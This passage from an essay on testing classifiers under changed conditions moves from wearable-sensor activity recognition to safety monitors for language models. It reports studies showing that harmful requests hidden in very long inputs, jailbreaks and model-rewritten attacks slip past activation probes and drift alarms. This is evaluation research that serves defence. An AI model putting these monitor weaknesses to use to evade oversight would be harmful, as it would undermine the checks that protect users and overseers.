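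A phone and a watch could each have their own classifier. If the watch strap comes loose, the two will start to disagree, and the monitor will detect it. But if both classifiers learned from young adults and label an older person's shuffling steps as standing, they will agree on the wrong answer. Classifiers trained on the same data tend to make the same mistakes, so agreement usually makes accuracy look higher than it is.

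In *Quantifying Uncertainty in Machine Learning-Based Pervasive Systems*, Balditsyn, Lalanda and colleagues (2025) compared three warning signals for activity recognition. They trained a network on data from 14 people, leaving out a fifteenth person and all recordings of running. The first signal is the error of a second network that tries to reconstruct hidden parts of each recording. The second is the distance from a recording window's embedding to the nearest cluster of training data. The third, Monte Carlo dropout, runs the classifier 100 times with random parts of the network switched off and measures how much its answers vary, which gives a measure of agreement without training several classifiers.

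Each signal's flag was red when the signal exceeded its 99th percentile for familiar windows, and green otherwise. The table shows how often the flag was right, meaning red for a wrong prediction or green for a correct one.

| Signal | Unseen activity | Unseen person | Unseen dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction error | 77.0% | 71.2% | 54.7% |
| Distance from training data | 70.2% | 73.0% | 70.3% |
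| Variation under dropout | 20.9% | 73.9% | 39.9% |
| Red if any of the three is red | 78.5% | 71.4% | 80.3% |

The network could not output "running", so all its predictions in the first column were wrong, and that column gives the share of running windows that got a red flag. Dropout flagged only a fifth of them. For the rest, the 100 dropout runs mostly gave the same wrong activity. Reconstruction error flagged most of the running windows but did poorly on the new dataset. Combining the signals helped most on that dataset, where the devices, their positions and some of the activities were new.

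On familiar data, the flags were right only about 80% of the time. This is puzzling because Balditsyn and colleagues report a classifier accuracy above 95% and a threshold that flags about 1% of windows, which together imply that the flags should be right at least 94% of the time. The differences between signals are therefore more informative than the percentages themselves.

### Recognizing and testing a moved sensor

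An assumption is easier to defend when it concerns one specific kind of change. Tang studied what happens when people put a watch on the other wrist or strap a sensor back on the wrong way round. The body moves as before, so the sensor records roughly the same motion, but on different axes or with some signs reversed. Switching wrists, for example, reverses the sign of one accelerometer axis and of the other two axes on the gyroscope.

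Tang's method, REFIT, leaves the trained classifier's weights alone and works in three steps.

1. Recognize the shift. The program compares simple statistics of the user's readings, such as averages and correlations between axes, with those of the training data. If they are within the range of the training users, it changes nothing. Otherwise, it tries six kinds of change: rotations, reflections, swapped channels, reversed signs, and changes of scale or zero level. It fits each to half of the user's windows and picks the one that removes most of the mismatch in the other half.
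2. Fix it. The program reverses the change before the readings reach the classifier, then updates the averages and spreads that the classifier uses to normalize its data.
3. Test the result. The program estimates the accuracy by average thresholded confidence. If the estimate is too low, it asks the user to put the sensor back in place.

Tang tested the first step on recordings from 133 people, adding artificial shifts to some and leaving others unchanged. REFIT gave the right answer in 74.9% of cases. A simpler method, which tried each correction and kept the one that made the classifier most confident, was right in 46.4%. The simpler method altered 65.3% of the sensors that hadn't moved, because some change of axes would usually raise the classifier's confidence. REFIT altered about 20% of them.

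Tang tested the accuracy estimate separately, on 2,202 real differences in placement among 65 people. For this test, the program searched all 48 ways of reordering the three axes and reversing their signs. A correction counted as successful if it brought accuracy within ten points of the classifier's accuracy with the sensor in its original place. Corrections succeeded for 84.2% of switches between left and right and 70.9% of re-attached sensors, but for only 1.4% of moves to another part of the body, where the motion is different.

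The accuracy estimate was a poor guide to which cases the program could fix before the correction, with an AUC of 68.6%, but the AUC rose to 92.5% after it. A mirrored signal and a signal from the wrong limb both look unfamiliar at first, but only the mirrored signal looks normal once the program has corrected the axes. For switches between left and right, the estimate's average error fell from 23 points to 7.

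Tang then tried a simple rule that kept a correction if the estimate was within ten points of the classifier's accuracy on held-out data from the training users. It kept 85.2% of the successful corrections and rejected 95.2% of the others. Nearly four-fifths of the cases were moves to another part of the body, which are comparatively easy to reject, but the AUC was still 91.4% among the left–right switches alone. Those switches were simulated, since participants wore sensors on both sides at once rather than moving a watch from one wrist to the other.

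The method also needs data from varied activities. In one dataset with simulated re-attachment, 256 windows drawn at random gave an accuracy of 85.1%, but 256 consecutive windows, about 21 minutes, gave 50.1%. Someone who lies down for 20 minutes has a different average acceleration from the training users, and the program can presumably treat this difference as a sign that the sensor has turned.

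### Drift detection for safety classifiers

*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) applied the KS statistic to four safety classifiers, which score how likely a request to a language model is to be harmful. Each test stream contained 500 harmless requests followed by 300 of a different kind. The five kinds included reworded harmful requests, requests in Singlish (Singapore's colloquial English), and jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get around a model's safety rules. Each combination of classifier, kind of request and window size (100 or 200 scores) was tested in 20 random repetitions, for a total of 800 tests.

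Leong counted a detection only if the alarm came after the change and the monitor raised none in a matching stream without a change. The monitor passed 694 of the 800 tests, or 86.8%. It eventually raised an alarm in all 800 changed streams, so the failures were false alarms, either before the change or in the matching stream. The average delay was 39.7 requests with a window of 100 and 45.6 with a window of 200. Averaged over both windows, the delay ranged from 23.5 requests for one classifier on jailbreaks to 93.9 for another on Singlish.

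False alarms became much more frequent when harmless traffic was more varied. Leong set the threshold on requests from one dataset, then tested one of the classifiers on a mixture that also included general chat, code, creative writing and longer conversations. The false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on the mixed traffic lowered it to 2.6%. The mixture left out any request that the classifier scored as probably harmful, including 62% of the creative writing, so ordinary traffic may differ even more from the requests used to set the original threshold.

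A small but persistent change is harder to detect. In a simulation with a window of 100, the KS monitor detected the change 80% of the time only when at least 20% of the requests were of the new kind. CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time, reached the same detection rate at 4% but needed about 930 requests. Its false alarm rate on mixed traffic is uncertain, because one run gave 100% and another under 7%.

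Leong states that the main limitation is that the tests measure whether the monitor detects constructed changes in the scores, not whether it detects a loss of accuracy. The new requests were mostly harmful and the reference requests were harmless, so even a perfect classifier would have set off the alarm by giving the harmful requests high scores. In one of the five conditions, the program cut long texts to their first 1,000 characters, which left only harmless text in two-thirds of the examples, and the monitor raised alarms in that condition too.

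### Labelling a small sample

A developer who needs to know the accuracy has to label some cases from actual use. The sample has to include cases that the classifier did not flag, because its misses are among them.

Suppose a stair detector processes 100,000 windows and flags 2,000. The developer labels 200 of the flagged windows and finds that 120 are stairs, so about 1,200 of the 2,000 are correct. The developer also labels 1,000 of the 98,000 unflagged windows at random and finds five with stairs, which suggests about 490 misses. The estimated sensitivity is 1,200 / (1,200 + 490), or 71%. The estimate of 490 misses is based on only five cases, so its standard error is large, about 219.

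Sampling by score gives a more precise estimate from the same 1,000 labels. Suppose 8,000 of the unflagged windows have scores just below the threshold and 5% of them are stairs, while the other 90,000 have very low scores and 0.1% are stairs. With 500 labels from each group, the standard error falls to about 149. The low-scoring group still needs labels because any confident misses would be in it. Even if none of its 500 labelled windows contained stairs, the group could still hold up to about 540 misses.

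The developer can also sample by condition, as in a stratified test, for example by labelling extra windows from phones in bags. Weighting each label by the number of windows it represents keeps the overall estimate correct. Labelling motion data usually means asking the wearer soon afterwards, and people who don't reply may differ from those who do.

The number of labels needed depends on the measure. If sensitivity to stairs is about 80%, estimating it with a 95% margin of error of ten percentage points requires about 62 independent windows that really contain stairs. A margin of five points requires 246, and three points requires 683. If 1% of all windows contain stairs, a random sample would need about 24,600 labels to include 246 such windows. As in any test, the windows should come from many different people.

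In *Regime-Conditional Verification*, Sandoval and Topcu (2026) combined a label-free alarm with labelled audits of a safety classifier. A small model used the classifier's internal state to estimate the probability that each verdict was wrong. They trained it separately for "safe" and "unsafe" verdicts, since a wrong "safe" verdict misses harm while a wrong "unsafe" verdict blocks something harmless. A version that used only the classifier's confidence caught far fewer missed harms, because the classifier was confident in many of its wrong "safe" verdicts.

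In 100 simulated episodes, Sandoval and Topcu added a new category of harmful content to recorded traffic. After each alarm, they used 300 labels to update the small model and a separate 300 to check the result, repeating the update up to four times. This restored performance to within five points of its earlier level in 79 episodes, using a median of 600 labels per episode. Even with 300 labels, the standard error of the measured sensitivity was three to seven points, because sensitivity is calculated only from the harmful items. The labels came from a language model applying a written policy, so they contain errors.

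Sandoval and Topcu also ran five sequences in which they added several new categories one after another. In two of them, the last category set off no alarm. Without an alarm there was no audit, so nobody could tell whether the change was harmless. A developer can check for harm in such cases by labelling a small sample at regular intervals, even without an alarm.

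## Do these designs work for classifiers that monitor language models?

Companies that run language models often use a separate classifier to look for harmful requests. Like a fall detector, this classifier is trained on one collection of inputs and then used on others. Reporting results by condition and holding out whole sources of data both work well here, and both have exposed failures that a single score did not show. The results are harder to interpret when the training and test data use different definitions of harm.

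*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested classifiers that look for requests for help with cyberattacks. This task is difficult because people defending computer systems ask many of the same questions as attackers. The findings informed the monitors that Google runs on Gemini, its main language model.

### What a probe reads

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token, every layer of the model produces a list of several thousand numbers, called activations, which represent the token in its context. An activation probe is a small classifier that takes these numbers as input. The probes in this study use activations from a layer halfway through the model.

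The model already computes the activations to answer the request, so the only extra computation is running the probe. Kramár and colleagues estimate that their probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as using a language model to judge each request.

The simplest kind, a linear probe, multiplies each of a token's activations by a learned weight and adds up the results to get a score for that token. It then combines the token scores into one score for the whole input, a step called aggregation. If the combined score is above a threshold, the probe flags the input.

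### How a long input hides a short harmful passage

Suppose a probe flags an input when its average token score is above 0, and it scores every token in a harmful passage +5 and every other token −1. A 200-token request with 100 harmful tokens averages +2, so the probe flags it. If the same 100 tokens appear in an input of 900,000 tokens, the average is −0.9993, which is almost impossible to distinguish from the −1 of an input with no harmful tokens.

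An attention probe instead takes a weighted average and learns which tokens to weight more heavily. This helps, but not enough for very long inputs. If each harmful token gets 400 times the weight of a harmless one, the harmful passage has 99.8% of the total weight in the short request but only 4.3% in the long one. The long input then scores −0.74, and the probe misses it.

Another option is to use only the highest-scoring token. MultiMax, a version by Kramár and colleagues, has several "heads" that each score tokens for a different pattern, and it adds up the highest score from each head. A harmful passage then counts fully no matter how long the input is. But a longer input usually contains more harmless tokens that could score highly by accident. If one harmless token in a million scores above the threshold, and tokens are independent, a harmless 200-token request has a 0.02% chance of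 a false alarm, while a harmless 900,000-token request has a 59% chance.

For most of their further tests, the researchers chose a compromise probe, which takes a weighted average over every run of ten neighbouring tokens and uses the highest of these averages. A harmful passage of 100 tokens completely fills many of these runs, so the length of the surrounding text does not dilute it. A single odd token also has less influence than in MultiMax.

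### Testing nine conditions

The researchers tested each classifier on four kinds of harmless input and five kinds of attack. They kept some of these kinds out of the training and validation data.

| Condition | In training data | In validation data |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short requests | Yes | Yes |
| Ordinary long inputs | No | No |
| Short harmless look-alikes | Yes | No |
| Multi-turn harmless look-alikes | Yes | No |
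| Short attacks | Yes | Yes |
| Long attacks | No | No |
| Multi-turn attacks | Yes | No |
| Existing jailbreaks | No | No |
| Attacks rewritten by a language model | No | No |

A look-alike is a harmless request that resembles an attack, such as a question about how a famous data breach happened. A multi-turn input is a conversation with several messages, and its intent may become clear only gradually. The ordinary long inputs were coding requests padded with public code to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The long attacks were harmful requests placed before, after or within similar code.

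Even the conditions that appear in the training, validation and test sets used data from different sources. The ordinary requests used for training came from one Google product, and those used for validation and testing came from another. The ordinary requests were all about non-coding subjects in the validation set and all about coding in the test set.

The researchers also checked for near copies, which make record-wise splits misleading. They set aside 1,711 of the 2,147 long attacks because those had been built from short requests in the training data, and kept the other 436.

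The researchers used validation data containing only short inputs to choose both the threshold and the version of each probe. They trained every probe 100 times from different random starting weights and kept the version with the lowest validation error. This lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with a typical version. As in the activity recognition studies, the version that did best on the test data was often much better than the chosen one.

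### The results by condition

The table shows the main error rates for six probes and for Gemini 2.5 Flash, a language model instructed to judge each input. "Missed" means the classifier failed to flag an attack, and "flagged" means it wrongly flagged a harmless input. The last column is the weighted total the researchers used to rank the classifiers.

| Classifier | Short attacks missed | Long attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Ordinary short flagged | Ordinary long flagged | Weighted error |
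|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, plain average | 13.69% | 99.13% | 63.32% | 1.05% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe | 9.98% | 87.88% | 35.91% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long inputs | 9.40% | 1.34% | 29.34% | 0.6% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| MultiMax, 20 heads | 9.51% | 0.0% | 20.85% | 1.12% | 82.14% | 38.14% |
| Highest ten-token average | 8.58% | 3.03% | 26.25% | 0.7% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
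| AlphaEvolve | 9.74% | 4.76% | 32.05% | 0.1% | 1.72% | 2.53% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 8.58% | 6.06% | 13.51% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The attention probe missed about one in ten short attacks and almost nine in ten long ones. A test on short inputs alone would have given no hint of this. (At one point the paper describes the attention probe's problem with long inputs as flagging too many, but the results show the opposite.)

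The MultiMax probe with 20 heads missed none of the long attacks, but it also flagged 82.14% of the ordinary long inputs. If it had been tested only on attacks, it would have seemed nearly perfect for long inputs. An evaluation therefore needs to include both harmful and harmless inputs at each length.

Multi-turn conversations remained difficult for every classifier, even though the probes' training data included some. Only 41 of the 3,175 training examples were multi-turn attacks, which may be too few. A shortage of examples can't be the whole explanation, because Gemini 2.5 Flash did not learn from these examples and still missed 13.51% of the multi-turn attacks. Only two of the sixteen classifiers missed fewer than 10% of these attacks, and both flagged over 70% of the multi-turn look-alikes.

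Some of these figures are imprecise. Every false positive rate for multi-turn look-alikes is a multiple of 1/61, which suggests there were only 61 such conversations. The ten-token probe flagged 11.48% of them, or seven, so the 95% margin of error is about eight points either way. Except for the probe trained on long inputs, the miss rates for long attacks are consistent with a test set of 231. A probe that misses none of 231 independent attacks could still have a true miss rate of up to about 1.3%.

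### How the weights hide the long attacks

The attention probe's weighted error was only 3.53% because the total gives long attacks very little weight. The researchers assigned a weight of 50 to false positives on ordinary requests, 2 to false positives on look-alikes and 5 to missed attacks. As printed, their formula applies these weights to each condition separately, which would give the attention probe a total of 7.3%. The published totals fit a different calculation, in which each weight applies to the average of a whole group:

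weighted error = (50 × average rate for ordinary inputs + 2 × average rate for look-alikes + 5 × average miss rate) / 57

There are two conditions with ordinary inputs, two with look-alikes and five with attacks. Each ordinary condition therefore gets a weight of 25, and each of the other seven gets a weight of 1. (Multiplying all of these by two gives the same result, so the totals are also consistent with weights of 50 and 2 for the separate conditions.)

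Long attacks make up 1/57 of the total, so missing 87.88% of them adds 1.54 percentage points, about as much as flagging 3.5% of ordinary long inputs would. Missing every long attack would add 1.75 points. If the attention probe had caught them all, with its other results unchanged, its total would have been 1.99%, slightly better than that of Gemini 2.5 Flash.

Weighting false positives heavily makes sense because attacks are rare. But nobody can tell from a total of 3.53% whether a classifier makes a few errors in every condition or fails almost completely in one.

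The weights can also reverse a ranking. In an earlier version, Kramár and colleagues gave missed attacks a weight of 1 instead of 5. With thresholds chosen to suit those weights, the attention probe missed 92.21% of long attacks, but its weighted error was only 0.94%, lower than Gemini 2.5 Flash's 1.32%. They later raised the weight because the miss rates were extremely high.

Anyone with separate results for short and long attacks can calculate the overall miss rate for their own mix of the two. If 1% of attacks were long, the attention probe would miss 10.8% of attacks and the ten-token probe would miss 8.5%. If half were long, the attention probe would miss 48.9% and the ten-token probe 5.8%. Attackers may send more long attacks because the monitor is bad at catching them, which is a strong reason to set a minimum result for each condition. For example, a developer could require a classifier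 to miss at most 10% of short attacks and 10% of long ones, and to flag at most 2% of ordinary inputs of either length. The ten-token probe would meet these requirements, but the attention probe and the 20-head MultiMax probe would not.

### Three ways to catch long attacks

Better aggregation solved most of the problem with long inputs. Although the ten-token probe was trained only on short conversations and requests, it missed just 3.03% of the long attacks and flagged 1.23% of the ordinary long inputs.

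AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program to improve its score, found a probe that did about as well overall as the ten-token probe. The difference was not statistically significant, and in simulated repeats of the whole training and selection process, the ten-token probe did better 51% of the time. The AlphaEvolve probe's result is weaker evidence of generalization to long inputs, because the score that guided the search included results on some long inputs.

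Adding long inputs to the training data also worked, reducing the attention probe's miss rate for long attacks from 87.88% to 1.34%. The design could therefore handle long inputs once it had been trained on some. However, training cost 22 times as much, because the activations for inputs of up to a million tokens do not fit in the memory of the chips that train the probe.

The 1.34% may also be too favourable. No whole number of misses out of 231 attacks gives that rate, but 23 misses out of 1,718 does, and 1,718 was the size of the long-attack test set before the researchers removed near copies. If the probe was tested on that larger set, some of the test requests had already appeared in its training data, and its result is not directly comparable with the others.

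The last approach uses two thresholds. It allows inputs that score below the lower one, flags those that score above the upper one, and sends the uncertain cases in between to a language model. Combining a probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash this way gave a lower weighted error than Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The paper gives the share of inputs sent to Flash as 8% in one place and about 3% in another.

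The error bars for most versions of this system overlap, so its advantage over Flash alone is uncertain. The researchers also picked the best versions by comparing many thresholds on the test data. They argue that this does little harm because they varied only one quantity, but picking them this way still makes the best result look slightly better than it is.

Referral can help only if the probe is uncertain when it is wrong. In the earlier example, the plain average gave a long input with a harmful passage almost exactly the same score as a harmless one, so the system would allow both without referring either to the language model. The choice of language model also matters, since Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a cheaper version, missed 55.41% of the long attacks on its own.

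None of these methods made the monitors reliable against jailbreaks. The ten-token probe missed 2.41% of the existing jailbreaks and 42.46% of the attacks rewritten by a language model. Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 8.74% and 20.65%, respectively.

### Holding out whole datasets

The Google DeepMind study held out conditions that its developers had anticipated. Leaving out a whole dataset can reveal differences that nobody anticipated, as it did in activity recognition.

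In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Fomin (2026) compared a random split with holding out one dataset at a time. He tested probes for jailbreaks, other harmful requests and prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in material that a language model reads, such as an email. The 18 public datasets he combined had about 105,000 examples, 47% of them malicious. A linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B had an AUC of 99.6% with a random split and 91.2% when he held out each dataset in turn. Across the four language models he tested, the gap ranged from 8.0 to 16.5 points.

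The cause resembles the one behind inflated record-wise scores. Six of the datasets contain only malicious examples and five contain only harmless ones, so an example's source often reveals its label. A separate classifier could identify the source 96.6% of the time. With a random split, a probe can therefore score well by learning, for instance, that anything resembling an office email is harmless.

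This shortcut explains only part of the loss in accuracy. In five datasets that contain both classes, accuracy was still 12.5 points lower when the dataset was left out of training. For the six datasets with an official test set, training the probe on other examples from the same dataset raised accuracy on that test set by anywhere from 1.2 to 25.4 points. Common remedies, such as reweighting the training examples, did not close the gap.

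The 91.2% should be interpreted with care because it pools scores from probes that Fomin trained on different data. A score of 0.7 from one probe may not mean the same as 0.7 from another, which can lower the pooled AUC even if each probe ranks its own examples well. The accuracy figures for single datasets don't have this problem, and they also show large losses.

The drop was larger in a shared task, a competition in which teams test their systems on the same hidden data. For one task in the competition, Condrey (2026, *Writerslogic at PAN 2026*) fine-tuned XLM-RoBERTa, a multilingual language model, to judge whether a language model's written reasoning was safe. Its macro F1 was 0.834 on validation data and 0.448 on the test data. Random guessing would score about 0.5 if safe and unsafe cases were equally common.

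The training examples were in a single language and averaged between 8,000 and 12,000 characters. The test examples averaged 424 characters and came in more than 15 languages. A test by condition should therefore include very short inputs as well as very long ones. Since length and language changed together, the result does not show how much either one contributed. A tester could find out by shortening some of the original examples and translating others.

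Validation scores were much higher than test scores for all four systems that had both, but the two systems that did better in validation also did better on the test. Condrey concludes that validation scores can be actively misleading, because the system with the best validation score, XLM-RoBERTa, did worst on the test. His results do not support this, since two simpler systems scored lower than XLM-RoBERTa on both sets, with 0.362 and 0.350 on the test.

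His best entry scored 0.660 using simpler questions, whose answers depend less on the length of the text. It used a language model to judge whether the original request was harmful, searched the reasoning for refusal phrases in 22 languages, and combined the results with other language models' verdicts. The entry came third of seven, so this approach helped but did not solve the problem.

In a related task, telling human solutions from machine-written ones, Condrey found that counting how often each feature occurs in new data can reveal, without labels, when a feature has become useless. One of his features looked for a "Final Answer" heading, which appeared in 93.6% of the training data but never in the test data. Like the drift alarms in the previous section, however, these counts don't measure how much accuracy has fallen.

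### When datasets define harm differently

A monitor can also lose accuracy because the people who labelled the new data followed different rules. *Beyond Linear Probes* (Oldfield, Torr and colleagues, 2025) trained probes on WildGuardMix, a large collection of harmful and harmless requests, and tested them on three other datasets. The table shows the results of two probes on two of those three datasets. The polynomial probe extends a linear probe by also using combinations of activations.

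| Dataset and probe | Harmful examples detected | Harmless examples flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat, linear | 78.7% | 12.5% | 32.8% |
| ToxicChat, polynomial | 82.2% | 8.0% | 44.4% |
| OpenAI-Moderation, linear | 85.4% | 32.6% | 54.1% |
| OpenAI-Moderation, polynomial | 90.0% | 32.0% | 56.0% |

On the third dataset, HarmBench, the probes detected at least 99% of 200 harmful requests. HarmBench has no harmless requests, so it could not be used to test whether the probes also flag those. On the other two datasets, between 44% and 67% of the flagged examples were labelled harmless.

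Oldfield and colleagues attribute the low precision mainly to different definitions of harm. For example, the probes flagged requests for a love story in which a girl dies and for pictures of bikinis, both of which ToxicChat's annotators had labelled harmless. The researchers find the probes' answers reasonable too. This is a concept shift, because the correct label changes while the text stays the same.

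The explanation is plausible, but the researchers picked the examples by hand, so the examples don't show how many of the errors it accounts for. On ToxicChat, much of the low precision comes from the base rate instead, since only about 7% of the examples are toxic. If half were toxic, the linear probe's precision would be 86% with the same detection and false positive rates. The evidence from OpenAI-Moderation is stronger because the probes flagged about a third of its harmless examples, and that rate does not depend on how common harmful ones are. But some of the errors there could come from an unfamiliar style of writing, since many of the examples are not requests to a language model.

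A tester can separate these causes by having people relabel a random sample of the disputed examples using the training definition. Suppose the probe flags 200 examples that the new dataset labels harmless. If the relabellers judge 150 of them harmful under the old definition, three-quarters of the apparent false alarms come from the change of definition, and the other 50 are ordinary mistakes. The tester should also relabel some examples that the probe did not flag, because the probe will appear to miss more harmful examples if the new definition counts more things as harmful.

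More training data with the old labels would not correct the 150, and might make the probe follow the old definition more closely. The developer has to decide which requests the product should refuse, write this down as a policy, and use it to label the validation and test data. A children's homework assistant and a tool for novelists could reasonably use different labels for the same violent story, and each would need its own test results.

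## What carries over to testing general-purpose AI systems, and what does not?

A monitor gives each input a yes-or-no answer, as a fall detector does. But the language model behind it writes text, reasons through problems and operates software, and translators, programmers and patients may all use the same model. Each test design has a counterpart for general-purpose systems like this. The same arithmetic also applies, but its assumptions are harder to check.

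| Design | For a sensor classifier | For a general-purpose system | Does the statistical argument survive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold out whole units | Person, site or dataset | Customer, codebase or task family | Yes, if the units were really absent from training |
| Report results by condition | Age, sensor position | Language, conversation length, tools, software setup | Yes |
| Reweight to the expected use | Mix of activities | Mix of requests in the expected traffic | Only while the success rate for each kind of request stays the same |
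| Remove or corrupt a stream | Loose sensor | Missing tool, or one that returns errors | Yes, for the faults tested |
| Label a sample from use | Windows | Conversations | Yes, if the grader is reliable |

A company that wants to know how well a coding assistant will work for new customers can set aside whole codebases for testing, as in a subject-wise split, if the codebases' owners resemble those customers. Tasks from one codebase share a programming language and a style, so the assistant's errors on them are correlated. If that correlation is 0.2, 1,000 tasks split evenly among 20 codebases provide about as much information as 93 independent tasks.

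Holding out task families gives weaker evidence than holding out customers. A tester can sample from a population of customers, but nobody has a list of all possible tasks, so a test covers only the families that somebody thought of. A high score on an unfamiliar kind of puzzle is little evidence that a system can draft legal documents well.

### One model, two setups

ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. A language model plays through a harness, a program that shows it each state of the game and carries out its moves. On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave two scores for one model on the same games: 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another. (The score depends on how few moves the model needs, as well as on whether it finishes.)

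With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it selects. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one move to the next and summarizes the conversation once it grows too long (compaction). Each headline figure is the best result from six settings for how much the model reasons before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
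|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

Reasoning effort changes the score by up to 45 points with the Standard harness and by only three with the Provider Adapter. A tester who varied the effort under one harness would therefore draw the wrong conclusion about its effect under the other.

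An older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed a similar effect. It scored 13.3% on the public games with the official harness and 38.3% when OpenAI retained the model's reasoning and turned on compaction, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). OpenAI argues that tests should use the same settings as its products. It has an interest in higher scores, but the argument is sound for predicting how well those products will work.

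ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare different companies' models under the same conditions, and the Provider Adapter to measure what a model can do with its maker's own features. A business that builds its own software around Astra should test that third setup. Comparing scores from different setups is misleading. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that news coverage, including TNW's own, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although Sol's score came from the Standard harness, on which Astra scored 62.7%.

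### Results by language and fluency

da Silva and Eicher (2026), in *Measuring the Cross-Lingual Comprehension Gap*, gave five models the same articles in English, Portuguese and 16 other languages. The questions and expected answers stayed the same, and the models always replied in English, so only the language of the article changed. The researchers scored replies by how many words they shared with the expected answer. On the harder questions, the average score was 0.456 for English articles and 0.078 lower for articles in the 16 target languages, a drop of about 17%. The 95% interval for the drop, 0.072 to 0.084, comes from a bootstrap that redraws whole articles.

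The scoring method may have caused part of the drop. A model can copy the expected words from an English article, but it has to translate a Portuguese one and may pick a correct synonym that gets no credit. Portuguese has plenty of training data but still had a gap of 0.061, and the average gap for the 16 other languages was only 0.016 larger. But when human judges comparing pairs of answers had a preference, they chose the one from the better-resourced language 61.6% of the time, so the scoring method probably doesn't explain the whole gap.

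Users also differ in how well they write English. Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, used a language model to translate real Chinese requests into English at several levels of fluency, then collected answers from 34 models to 5,000 of the translations. They rated each aspect of the writing, such as spelling and punctuation, on a four-point scale. One extra point was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, while a model ten times as large gave answers about 0.21 points better. The effects of writing quality are modest, though a user may be weak in several aspects at once. The requests only imitate non-native writing, and the answers were graded by a language model whose grades matched human grades only moderately (a correlation of 0.55).

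### Results by conversation form

People often explain what they want over several messages. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, imitated this by splitting complete instructions across messages. In one arithmetic problem, the user first asks how long Jay needs to prepare for a snowball fight, then adds in later messages that he makes 20 snowballs an hour, wants 60, and loses two every 15 minutes. Across 15 models and six kinds of task, performance was on average 39% lower than with the complete instruction. When the models received all the pieces in one message, they kept 95% of their performance on the complete instruction, so the rewording explains little of the loss.

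The researchers ran each conversation ten times. For the same split instruction, the best and worst runs differed by about 50 points on average. A test that runs each task once can estimate the average score, but it can't show that the same request may succeed for one user and fail for another.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with newer models. GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points, Grok 4.5 lost 16.4 and the much smaller Qwen3-14B lost 22.4. Grok did best with complete instructions in a single message, but Luna lost fewer points, so rankings from single messages may not hold in conversations.

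They then replayed the conversations with the same user messages but replaced each of the model's earlier replies with the word "Acknowledged". On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this turned 303 of 595 failures into successes and 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. Some of these reversals would probably occur in any rerun. When the researchers repeated 60 similar replacements of single replies, only 43 gave the same kind of result every time. Padding the replacements to the original length made almost no difference to the average benefit, so some of the harm comes from what the model wrote earlier, and "long conversation" doesn't fully describe the condition.

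A language model's replies become part of its later input, so two models that receive the same user messages soon have different conversations as input. This doesn't happen with a sensor classifier such as a stair detector, whose answers don't change how its wearer walks.

The cause of the loss is disputed. Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that the model has the necessary ability and that the loss comes from a misunderstanding between user and model. The cause matters for choosing a remedy, but the user gets a wrong answer either way.

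### Does broad training make these tests redundant?

A shuffling walk is new to a stair detector trained on ten young men, but few conditions may be new to a large language model, because its training text covers many languages and styles. If so, testing the model separately under each condition would waste effort.

The best evidence for this view is *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (Peter, Vilar and colleagues, 2025), in which Google researchers tested models on 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. At first, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French. But some of the translations were wrong, and the program that extracted the answers misread French numbers, in which 2.000 means two thousand. After the researchers corrected both problems, the scores were 99.6% and 98.4%. For three of the strongest models, scores in any two languages differed by no more than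 two points.

Other results are consistent with this. In *M-GATE* (2026), the average score for translating languages with little training data rose from 0.33 to 0.51 across successive models. In *MIRAGE* (2026), which tests whether models can use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 kept 94.0% of its correct answers late in long conversations.

These findings justify fewer tests in some conditions, such as easy arithmetic in a widely used language, but not a general exemption. Smaller models in the Google study still had large gaps between languages after the corrections. GPT OSS 20B, for example, scored 99.6% in English and 81.2% in Swahili. The correction method also favoured small gaps. The researchers retranslated questions that most strong models got wrong, then kept retranslating or rewording each one until a model could solve it. This repairs bad translations, but it may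 also remove questions that were hard because the models know the language less well.

Harder tasks show larger differences between high-resource and low-resource languages. *M-GATE* reports an average of 0.85 for high-resource languages and 0.51 for low-resource ones. *Round-Trip Translation Reveals What Frontier Multilingual Benchmarks Miss* (2026) reports that the best model scores 91.0 on groups of high-resource languages and 75.4 on low-resource ones, where the next-best model falls to 43.7. A developer who tested only in French and German would have little warning of these gaps.

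Strong models can still do worse in conversations. In *ThReadMed-QA* (2026), which uses real patients' questions, GPT-5's average score fell from 75.2 on the first question to 59.0 on the third, though the follow-up questions may have been harder. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026), which compares conversations with single-message versions of the same problems, reports relative losses of up to about 30% when users changed their minds partway through. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 differed by 36 points between harnesses at the same maximum reasoning effort, so the setup still mattered despite broad training.

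### Sampling tests from real traffic

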